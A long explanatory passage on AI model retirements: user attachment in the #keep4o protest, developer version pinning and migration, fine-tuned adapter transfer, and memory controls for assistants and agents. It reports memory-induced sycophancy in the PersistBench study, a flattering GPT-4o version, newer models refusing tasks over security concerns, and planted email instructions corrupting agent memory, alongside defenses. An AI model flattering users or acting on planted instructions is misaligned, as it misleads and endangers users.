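Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days of the protest. Two people read every post and marked signs of attachment or dependence. About 27 percent of posts expressed a relational attachment to GPT-4o, about 13 percent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as relying on the model for work, and 6 percent expressed both.

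The posts about work come closest to the translator's situation. These users had learned the model's quirks, developed ways of prompting it and arranged their work around its output. One of them described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and called its removal without notice a huge blow. They lost an accumulated investment, but it was mostly their own knowledge of how to use one model. The 13 percent figure may also overstate how common this loss was, because Lai's codebook counts feeling understood and forming a one-sided emotional bond as signs of instrumental dependency. Some of these posts may therefore have had little to do with work.

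In the posts about attachment, people often treated the companion and the model as the same thing. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he’s not Rui." Someone who thinks this way would gain nothing from a perfect transfer of saved memories to GPT-5.

Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into public protest. Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about lost choice and, separately, for the language of rights, such as consent, agency and a say in the platform's decisions. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9 percent of the rest. The language of grief and friendship was only slightly more common in posts that mentioned lost choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

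Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6 percent) also contained rights-based protest. The rate was 14.6 percent in the 41 posts that described the removal of choice in milder terms, no higher than in posts that barely mentioned choice or did not mention it at all. The overall difference therefore depends heavily on those 16 posts. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the whole collection, so a few people could have written many of the 16. It is also unsurprising that someone angry enough to write "forced" would write about rights. Lai calls the pattern suggestive and does not claim that losing the choice caused the protest.

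Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, dated from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories Wu defined. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
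| Style and quality of the responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized support and shared history | 11% |

Stored state belongs mainly in the last category, which was the least common of the six and also includes practical help with work, study and everyday decisions. The share of posts that involve stored state could still be higher than 11 percent, because a continuing relationship may also depend on what the assistant remembers. Of the posts that cited personalized support or shared history, 63 percent also cited the relationship. The sorting is also uncertain, because a person who recoded 200 posts agreed only moderately with the majority of five language models on this category, and Wu has not finished checking the rest.

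The posts that made demands are more informative. In about 46 percent of them, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Users wanted continued access to GPT-4o in 42 percent, more control over which model they used in 20 percent, and long-term preservation of the model, for example through a fixed version or published weights, in 4 percent. People whose notes had vanished would presumably have asked for them back, but none of Wu's categories covers the recovery of lost memories or chats, and only 1 percent of posts with demands fell under "other".

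Individual comments often combine several losses. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who said the previous model had felt like a friend and that the bond was gone, then asked OpenAI to let people choose it again. This user might have been content with a new model that felt the same, or with the option to use the old one, and counting the themes in posts cannot show which.

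### When the companion itself disappears

Shutdowns are a useful comparison because they take away the model, the choice and usually the stored state together. Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, surveyed 60 of those affected. A few said they were disappointed and others were deeply distraught, according to the university.

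According to Lai's account of the resulting paper, people's reactions depended on what they thought the companion was. Some regarded it as an idea or a set of data that could move, and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it existed only in that app, and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died. An export of the companion's memories and settings could make a real difference to the people trying to move it. Lai argues that the #keep4o protesters mostly thought of GPT-4o as something that could not be moved, which would explain why so few of them wrote about moving elsewhere. In Wu's figures, only 2 percent of interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to make the transition.

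A shutdown in China led to more discussion of saving things. In July 2026, new rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect there, and ByteDance withdrew the agents users had built on its assistant Doubao. Sixth Tone reported that users had three months to move their characters to a sister app before ByteDance permanently deleted them. Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion features at once. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 posts about the Doubao closure from the social network Weibo and followed 114 accounts that posted both before and after it.

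Between the announcement and the closure, 20 percent of these accounts' posts discussed saving records, 13 percent discussed moving a persona to another service, and 4 percent discussed rebuilding one. Fewer than 2 percent discussed simply using another service for the same purpose. Accounts that wrote more about companionship, farewell or shared history before the closure also wrote more about saving and rebuilding afterwards. For every 10 percentage points more of such language, the odds that a later post discussed rebuilding a persona were about 51 percent higher, and the odds that it discussed saving records were about 15 percent higher. These estimates adjust for how much each account had already written on the same subject.

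When a deletion date approached, people who cared about an agent tried to protect its stored state, or at least talked about doing so. But 43 percent of the posts opposed the closure or asked for the service to continue, more than twice as many as discussed saving records. Comparisons with #keep4o require caution because Ling and Zou's search terms included words for preservation and migration, which would have drawn in more posts on those subjects.

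In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied what happens when people try to restore a chatbot companion from saved material. They started with about 308,000 posts from five Reddit communities devoted to chatbots and AI relationships. They used a language model to find posts about losing a companion, then read about 800 closely, stopping when further posts revealed nothing new. This method can show how people react, but not how common each reaction is.

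Many users saw their companion as separate from the company and the model that ran it. They spoke of it as a captive whom the platform had altered or silenced, and gathered character descriptions, chat logs and copies of memories to bring it back. One person reported having "partially" revived a companion on Gemini. Another, who had saved far more than most people do, wrote, "I have archives of our conversations, adventures, letters and memories", and described repeatedly loading them into a chatbot, but the companion failed each time.

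Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people who think a loss is reversible tend to get stuck attempting such repairs, while those who think it final are more likely to reflect and move on. Their own classification only partly supports this, since it lists repeated attempts at repair as a frequent response in all seven patterns they identified, including the one in which users believed the companion had gone for good. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the experiment in which an option to revert reduced mourning. The difference may be that participants in the experiment could rely on being able to revert, whereas the Reddit users had only fragments of the companion and hoped to restore it.

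The MIT researchers also report more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. Someone who deletes a companion loses at least as much stored state as someone whose provider changes the model, so this finding suggests that choice matters separately from how much is lost. Another possible explanation is that people delete a companion only once they are ready to do without it.

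### Was stored state the reason?

Most GPT-4o users probably kept their saved memories when the model was retired, because model updates usually leave memories in place and OpenAI's announcement did not mention deleting them. If so, the protest over its retirement, the largest recorded against an AI update, was mainly about the model's manner, the skills people had built around it and the lack of choice. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial is consistent with this, since memory did not make people feel closer to the model.

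Stored state may still have played some part, because surviving notes can be less useful after an update. Suppose the translator has 40 notes that each save her the same amount of time, 4 hours a month in total, and a new model fails to use a quarter of the relevant ones. She loses an hour a month even though all her notes are still there. She might say that the assistant "doesn't know me any more", and a researcher might classify her complaint as being about the relationship or the quality of the responses rather than stored state.

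The events of August 2025 can't separate these explanations because OpenAI restored the familiar model and the ability to choose at the same time. An experiment could separate them by offering regular users a choice between the new model with all their saved notes and the old model with an empty memory. People who picked the old model would show that they valued its manner and their own habits more than their notes. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers could let some participants pick an assistant and assign others to the same assistants, then compare their satisfaction. No published study appears to have done this. The translator would probably keep her notes, since she can learn to phrase requests differently in a few weeks, while Rui's owner would take the old model.

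### How many people resisted?

The studies of protest are weak evidence about ordinary users. Lai's 381 accounts and Wu's 6,270 belong to people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag, and the Reddit communities attract people with unusually strong ties to a chatbot. The best available evidence on the other side is OpenAI's announcement that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by January 2026.

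That figure makes the resistance look smaller than it was. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. The figure also leaves out people who used the model only once or twice a week and people who had already left ChatGPT. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 percent is several hundred thousand people.

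Even so, the 0.1 percent share choosing GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difficulty of switching keeps most people on an old model. The large majority used ChatGPT's default model, and many who had once preferred GPT-4o may have adapted during the six months OpenAI gave them. OpenAI has not published the share who chose GPT-4o in August 2025, which would show whether the number fell as people formed new habits or was tiny from the start.

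A small group of users can still affect everyone's software. Luka restored Replika's earlier behavior for all its existing users within two months of removing it, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o running for half a year after replacing it. Both companies were responding to a small number of paying customers who complained very publicly. The translator, who would lose hours of work and has no public campaign to join, would more likely grumble and adapt.

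## Why do developers stay on old models, and what does fine-tuning add?

OpenAI decides when ChatGPT's users get a new model, but software developers have more control. Their programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), a channel between programs, and each request specifies which model should answer. The translator's agency could have kept its job-sorting software on a 2024 model for two years while ChatGPT's default changed several times.

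Developers stay on old models for different reasons than the people who protested over GPT-4o. Few developers mourn a model, but many have written instructions, tests and code around one model's behavior, and some have paid to train their own version.

### Pinning a version

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, distinguishes two kinds of model name. The first is an alias, such as "gpt-4o", which OpenAI can point to a newer version without notice, so the model's weights, built-in prompts and safety filters can all change. The second is a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which always refers to the same version. A developer who uses a dated name has a *pinned snapshot*, a fixed version that the software keeps calling until the provider retires it.

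Pinning a model version is itself a restriction, but the model's behavior can still change because the provider operates the servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse although nothing in the API had changed. One of the faults misrouted up to 16 percent of requests.

### How a better model breaks working software

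A model can be more accurate on average and still fail at things its predecessor did well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model loses:

$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1],$$

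where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the agency's software sorts 1,000 incoming jobs by subject. The old model gets 850 right and the new one 900, but the new one gets 60 of those 850 wrong while correctly sorting 110 of the 150 the old model missed. Its negative flip rate is 60/850, or about 7 percent. Staff know where the old model fails and catch each of those errors for $2, whereas an unfamiliar error reaches a client and costs $10. The old model's mistakes then cost the agency $300 and the new model's cost $680. Once staff have learned the new model's weak spots, its mistakes cost $200, so the agency gains from the update only if it keeps the new model past the transition.

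Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive models with public weights. Each newer model was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved 121 to 296, and each newer model failed 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The researchers looked for a way to predict which correct answers an update would lose, such as low confidence from the new model, but found none that worked across tasks and updates.

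The largest recent loss comes from a study of search. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how well a passage answers a query and compared the grades with people's. They changed only the model, not the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched the human grade for 56 percent of passages in one test set and 60 percent in another. Its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched it for 36 and 39 percent.

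Yu and colleagues say GPT-5 mini lost 28.0 percent of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments, but their accuracy figures imply a larger loss. Losing 28 percent of the correct judgments would lower accuracy by about 16 points at most, and it fell by about 21. The 28.0 percent figure fits if it is a share of all judgments, in which case GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of what GPT-4o mini had got right.

GPT-5 mini did better than the older model, however, when the researchers gave both a more structured method, with a fixed list of questions to check against each passage. The first set of instructions apparently suited the old model but not the new one. Smaller updates also broke fewer judgments. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, two Google models released within months of each other, broke only 2.3 percent.

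### What migration involves

Instructions have to fit the model they run on, so developers who switch models also have to test and revise their prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does this. Engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run a broader set of tests on the current workload and add any new failures to the first set. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut the time to a couple of weeks.

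Developers have to migrate often. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. It also notes that migrating is easier than building the product in one way, because the old model's answers set a benchmark for acceptable quality. Developers can use that benchmark only if the old model is still running or someone has saved its answers.

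Some of the work of switching models lies outside the prompts. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* explains that the company had built its code reviewer's search tools for older models, which looked things up less often and needed more information from each lookup. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's suggested replacement for several 2024 and 2025 models, costs less per token (a word or part of a word) than any of them. But Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that by default it reasons at length before answering, which can raise the total cost, slow the software down and break older code that lets the model call other programs.

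*When the Model Retires* (2026) found that in open-source applications, four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice. Some of these developers may have stayed because switching was expensive, but others had probably forgotten which model their software used, so late migration doesn't by itself show lock-in.

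Developers can adopt a new model and still send difficult requests to the old one, but this may not help much. Sheng and Lu tried it with the riskiest 10 percent of requests, and only one of the three updates they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the older version got some requests wrong that the newer one would have answered correctly. The method also stops working when the provider retires the old model.

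### Why fine-tuned weights do not transfer

An agency that has only written prompts can take them to a new model and revise them. Fine-tuned weights are much harder to take along. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the base model alone and trains an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. If a layer of the base model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

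$$Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts. For one model with 1.7 billion weights, the adapter had 17.4 million, about 1 percent as many.

The product $BA$ corrects one particular $W$. As a much simplified example, suppose the base model scores "wheel" 5 and "impeller" 3 as translations of *Laufrad*. The agency's adapter adds 3 to "impeller", raising it to 6, so the model chooses it. A new base model scores "wheel" 8 and "impeller" 4. The same adapter raises "impeller" only to 7, so the model goes back to writing "wheel" in pump manuals.

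Often the old adapter won't load on a new model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Alibaba's Qwen models that cut the number of layers from 28 to 24 and replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with a different type, so some of the matrices the adapter was meant to correct no longer existed. The update also enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

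The agency can reuse its training data with any model that accepts fine-tuning, because the data consists of past translations stored as pairs of German and English texts. If the agency kept these examples and can find a base model to train, its loss in the rebuild calculation used for the translator is mainly the cost of another round of training and testing.

### Moving an adapter to a new model

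Chen and colleagues measured how changing the base model affects personalization. They trained adapters for 19 people on films each person had tagged, then tested whether the model chose the same tag, from a set of 15, as that person did for other films. The table gives results for an update from one 4-billion-weight version of Qwen to another, with the negative flip rate in the last column.

| What the phone runs | Accuracy | Correct answers lost |
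|---|---|---|
| Old model with the person's adapter | 58.9% | – |
| New model with no adapter | 34.3% | 53% |
| New model with a general film-tagging adapter | 46.7% | 38% |
| The same, with eight of the person's own examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 32% |
| New model retrained on the person's tags | 61.2% | 15% |
| New model trained to imitate the old one | 59.5% | 15% |

Losing the personal adapter lowered performance by 12 percentage points, even though the phone had a newer model and a general adapter for the task. Retraining reversed the entire drop but required the person's original tags, which a phone may not have kept.

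The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method, Heirloom, which doesn't need the tags. The old personalized model gives each of the 15 tags a probability for each stored film description. The phone saves these probabilities, unloads the old model and trains a new adapter to reproduce them. If the old model gave "dark comedy" and "violence" similar probabilities for a film, the new one learns to do the same. On a OnePlus 15 phone, the process took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. Heirloom did less well on other tasks, and retraining was still better at writing headlines in a person's style.

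Attempts to move adapter weights to a new model have had mixed results. When an update changed Qwen's weights but kept its structure, the old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Chen and colleagues also tried a published method for mapping adapter weights onto a differently built model, using two versions of Microsoft's Phi. Accuracy was 8.9 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the new model with no adapter. They had to write their own version of the method, which may partly explain the failure. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports more promising results from moving adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without any training data.

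A partial transfer can still save work. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of Meta's Llama to imitate an update, then attached an adapter made for the original. The adapter worked less well than it had before the update, but better than having none. Their method adjusts the old adapter's influence, then briefly retrains it. This reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested. For a company with 2,000 adapters, each needing four hours on one processor, full retraining would take 8,000 processor-hours per update.

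These weight-based methods require both models' weights, which OpenAI's customers don't have. Customers could instead train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. For example, an agency that had lost its training data could run a few thousand sentences through its fine-tuned model, save the translations and train another model on them, if its contract allowed this. It would have to collect the translations before the old model shut down.

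### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models without going through its sales staff. The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists retirements, and from later revisions of that page.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
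| October 14, 2026 | OpenAI gives notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| January 6, 2027 | No customer can start a new fine-tuning job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned versions of them stop working |

An agency that trained a model on GPT-4.1 on January 5 could use it for nine days. After that, the agency would still have its translations, but, as Digital Matters notes, OpenAI has no base model left to train on them.

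OpenAI also gave GPT-4.1's customers only three months' notice, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Its policy sets a minimum of six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The minimum is three months for specialized variants, such as those for chat or coding, but OpenAI doesn't list GPT-4.1 as an example, and it gave six months' notice for both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's entry for the retirement gives no reason. Under the policy, some developers may be able to negotiate dedicated capacity with the sales team after a shutdown.

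OpenAI's wording made planning harder. The company said fine-tuned models would stop only when their base model was "deprecated", but it defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out that, read literally, this meant the fine-tuned models should have stopped in April, but they were still answering requests in October. The same OpenAI page also still carried a 2023 statement about earlier retirements, which said that fine-tuned models would not be affected.

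Developers who follow OpenAI's advice on replacements may soon have to switch again. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.4 nano. On October 1, three weeks before the fine-tuned versions stopped, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would retire on April 1, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled its tools for storing prompts and running tests to close on November 30, 2026, so some customers had to move their test suite at the same time as the software it checked.

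### Terms at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and keeps them available for longer. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires the base model and run the result for another year. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will run until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. The agency could therefore take its translations to Microsoft, fine-tune the same base model again and gain at least a year. For ordinary models, Microsoft promises at least 12 months of availability and another six for existing customers, according to a copy of its *Model retirements* policy.

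*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic were still offering fine-tuning to businesses in May 2026, Google through its cloud service Vertex AI and Anthropic through Amazon's Bedrock. Google's customers have had trouble finding out how long a fine-tuned model will last. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked whether it would stop working when the base model shut down, which was scheduled for October 17, 2026, and whether any Gemini 3 model would accept fine-tuning.

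Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model, compared with OpenAI's six months. Anthropic's models are also short-lived. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5, which will then be less than fourteen months old.

### Do newer models need less fine-tuning?

In an email to developers, which Sawers quotes, OpenAI argued that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It said that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. A year earlier, in its guide for businesses, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

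Some practitioners agree. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote in a LinkedIn post cited by Sawers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a leading model the right context. Laurie Voss of Arize thinks the market has split between a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, which train models more than ever, and most others, which improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

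Developers on OpenAI's forum were less happy. In the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether they had "wasted money and compute" on a model they would soon be unable to use. Another complained that new models' prices had risen and that developers could no longer experiment, only call finished products. A participant wrongly reassured the others that GPT-4.1 would get six months' notice before it shut down.

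Chen and colleagues' results partly test OpenAI's argument, because in one comparison they put a person's own examples in the prompt instead of training on them. With eight examples, accuracy was 6 to 15 points below the old personalized model's, depending on the update, so prompting was a poor substitute for training in that experiment. But the models were small enough for a phone, and GPT-5.5 would probably learn more from the same examples. It also matters what the training taught. A strong model will follow a glossary the agency puts in the prompt, but the agency's preferences about rhythm and word order would be harder to replace this way, because no one has written them down.

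### The safety of staying and of moving

Keeping an old version is a safety risk because a pinned model doesn't benefit from what its developer later learns about making models safer. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI thought more likely than GPT-5 to make users dependent. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, it also retired an API alias for ChatGPT's version of the model, giving developers about three months to migrate, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. But the dated snapshots will stay available until January 2027, so a companion app could offer the model for eleven months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

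The safety case for pinning a model version is that the developer knows how it behaves. A developer who had pinned the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o did not receive the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Chishti and colleagues argue that developers should block an update until it meets conditions they have set themselves. The developer of a coding tool might require that 95 percent of database tasks pass their tests, all structured output has a valid format, and no security check fails. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk prevents a large improvement in one from hiding a failure in another.

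They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Database and login code mostly kept working between versions, but structured output often broke. One function passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change to Anthropic's systems. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's answers could also explain the failure.

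It can be hard to tell a regression from a safety improvement. In one of their results, Claude Haiku 3.5 received a prompt with missing data and produced the requested output anyway, while three later models returned an empty result, citing security concerns. Software that expected a full answer would fail with the newer models, and its developer might go back to Haiku 3.5 to make it work again. But the newer models' training may have been intended to produce that refusal.

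Adapter transfer raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that a new model trained to imitate the old one kept more of the old model's mistakes than a model retrained on the person's own tags. Imitation could also pass on anything harmful the old model had learned. With retraining, the agency can review the examples first.

The developer who decides whether to stay on an old model often bears only part of the risk. Migration takes the agency's engineers weeks, while a missed safety fix may mostly hurt clients or the public. As with the translator's suspect memory, this gives the agency a reason to wait too long. A retirement date limits how long a developer can wait, and OpenAI's policy lets the company move that date forward for safety reasons. But a retirement date also forces developers off pinned versions that were working safely, and if they have only three months to test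 the replacement, some will adopt it before they know how it fails.

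## How do users limit what an assistant remembers and can reach?

In late 2026, people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly can turn memory off entirely, or only for one project or conversation. The narrower options matter because someone with a year of useful notes is unlikely to give them all up to keep one subject private. Businesses that build their own agents can also decide which notes an agent may change.

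### What each restriction blocks

A memory restriction can stop an assistant from using old notes, saving new ones, or both. Blocking old notes keeps mistakes and private details already in memory out of the current answer. Stopping the assistant from saving new notes protects later answers from anything in the current conversation, including text someone planted in an email.

| Restriction | Uses old notes? | Saves new ones? | What the user gives up |
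|---|---|---|---|
| Memory paused for the whole account | No | No | All stored notes, in every chat, until memory is back on |
| Personalized temporary chat (ChatGPT) | Yes | No | Whatever the assistant would have learned from this chat |
| Unpersonalized temporary chat (ChatGPT) or incognito chat (Claude) | No | No | All personalization, for one chat |
| Memory confined to a project | Only the project's | Only for the project | General preferences, which the user must restate in each project |
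| Deleting one entry | All the others | Yes | One note |
| Separate account | Only that account's | Only to that account | Shared preferences, which the user must teach twice |
| Read-only memory files | Yes | No | The agent's ability to learn from its work |
| Approval before saving | Yes | Only what the user approves | The time it takes to read each draft |
| Sandboxed agent with no memory attached | No | No | All notes, plus files and accounts outside the sandbox |

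The time a user loses to a restriction depends mostly on how much of their work it covers. Suppose memory saves the translator 4 hours a month, spread evenly over her work, and confidential contracts make up a twentieth of that work. She would lose 4 hours by pausing memory for a month, but only 12 minutes by using incognito chats for the contracts alone.

The settings for single conversations are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users choose between a personalized and an unpersonalized temporary chat before they send the first message. *ChatGPT*, Zahn's (2026) report for the technology site Notebookcheck, dates this choice to late August 2026. The personalized version is the default, so if the translator opens a temporary chat for a fresh opinion, her old notes may still influence the answer. If she saves either kind, it becomes an ordinary chat and can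 add to memory.

Claude users can turn memory off for one chat and leave it on everywhere else. But that chat stays in their history, and Anthropic warns that Claude can still find it when searching past chats from another conversation. An incognito chat avoids this, but Anthropic keeps a copy of it for 30 days by default, and the owner of a company account can export it.

Confining memory to a project helps people keep each client's information separate. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on one another but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats can't draw on them. When a user switches an existing project to this setting, OpenAI also removes the project's information from the memory used elsewhere. With this setting, the translator would have to repeat her preference for British spelling in the project's instructions,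 and she couldn't see a list of what ChatGPT remembers about the project.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project's memory as a separate space. Claude now combines a project's memory with the user's general memory by default, and chats outside the project can use what Claude learned inside it. Someone who relied on the separation to protect a client's information has to turn off "Use account memory" in each project.

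In another respect, companies now lose less when they restrict memory. When the owner of a company's account turns memory off, Anthropic no longer deletes employees' entries, so the owner can later restore them intact. But employees can't view or delete their entries while memory is off. If a false entry prompted the shutdown, anyone looking for it has to search an export of the company's data.

Deleting a single entry is the least burdensome option for users, provided they can find it. ChatGPT also offers "Don't mention this again", which is easy to mistake for deletion. OpenAI says this option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete the original source.

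Some people may need a second account to keep private notes separate from work. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reported that users with memory on could not stop Claude's chats and its office agent, Cowork, from sharing that memory. Anthropic has since let users turn memory off for a single task, but then the agent can't use its work notes either.

### Limits on agents

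Developers who build agents can set stricter limits. On Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, each session starts with no memory unless the developer attaches a *memory store*, a collection of text files that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, developers can make a store read-only, so the file system rejects any attempt to change it.

A session can have up to eight stores, so the translator's agency could give all its agents a read-only glossary and give each translator a separate store that agents can write to. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also suggests this division. A malicious email might then corrupt one translator's notes but not the glossary. But a person at the agency would have to add each new term by hand.

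A sandbox alone doesn't provide this protection, because a writable store carries text from one session to the next, and agents can share a store. If one agent saves a false instruction on Monday, another can read it in a new sandbox on Tuesday. Leaving out the store prevents this but loses every note. Making the store read-only also prevents it, and agents lose only the ability to save new notes.

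Requiring approval lets an agent keep learning, but only from notes a person has read. In the coding tool described in Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review*, the agent drafts a memory and the user approves, edits or discards it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows developers how to build an agent that pauses for approval before every addition to a knowledge base and can undo additions that turn out to be wrong. Frequent prompts are tedious and make the important ones harder to notice, so Microsoft (2026) lets developers allow reading without a prompt, while the agent still asks before it saves or deletes a file.

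Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how often the agent asks. If the translator's agent drafts five memories a day for 240 working days and she spends ten seconds reviewing each memory, she loses 3 hours and 20 minutes a year, worth $167 at her rate of $50 an hour. Since each percentage point of risk removed is worth $31, approval pays for itself only if it makes a corrupted memory at least 5.4 percentage points less likely over the year.

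### Why limit a memory that nobody has tampered with?

Users may want limits even when nobody is attacking them, because an assistant can misunderstand an honest remark. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant might conclude that the user is no longer allergic and save that as a fact. European law gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, and California's privacy law also covers inferences that companies use to profile consumers. But people have to notice the mistake before they can use these rights.

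A note can also become outdated. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents *Memora*, a test of long-term memory that uses simulated conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals. In the longest version, which covers three months, each person's history averages almost 1,200 changes to memory, and more than a third of these update or delete something. The four language models and six memory systems tested often reused facts that the user had changed or withdrawn. Telling an assistant that something is no longer true may therefore be less reliable than deleting the old entry and the chat it came from.

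Other users, such as the software developer Simon Willison, want to decide what counts as relevant rather than remove false information. Willison had asked for precise control over which old conversations ChatGPT considers, and when OpenAI introduced project-only memory, he called it the feature he had most wanted.

### Leakage and flattery in *PersistBench*

Pulipaka and colleagues designed *PersistBench* mainly to measure two kinds of harm that accurate memories can cause. One is *cross-domain leakage*, in which a memory intrudes on the answer to an unrelated question. The other is *memory-induced sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear because it has stored their beliefs. For example, an assistant might store the translator's view that machine translation ruins technical manuals. If she later asks a neutral question about machine translation's error rate, a sycophantic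 answer would support her view regardless of the evidence.

The benchmark has 200 cases for each harm and 100 that test useful memory. A model wrote sets of memories and questions, and a search program repeatedly varied them to find the ones that most reliably made three other models fail. The researchers then tried the best cases on more models, added unrelated memories, and had people check every case. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

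| Measure | Median of 18 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 53% | 4% (GPT-5.2) | 91% (Qwen3-235B, reasoning version) |
| Memory-induced sycophancy | 97.8% | 59% (GPT-5.2) | 100% (three models) |

Leakage was worst when memories about education influenced answers about health. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the specific memories in each case caused most of it. Turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it, which suggests that memory strengthened a tendency the models already had.

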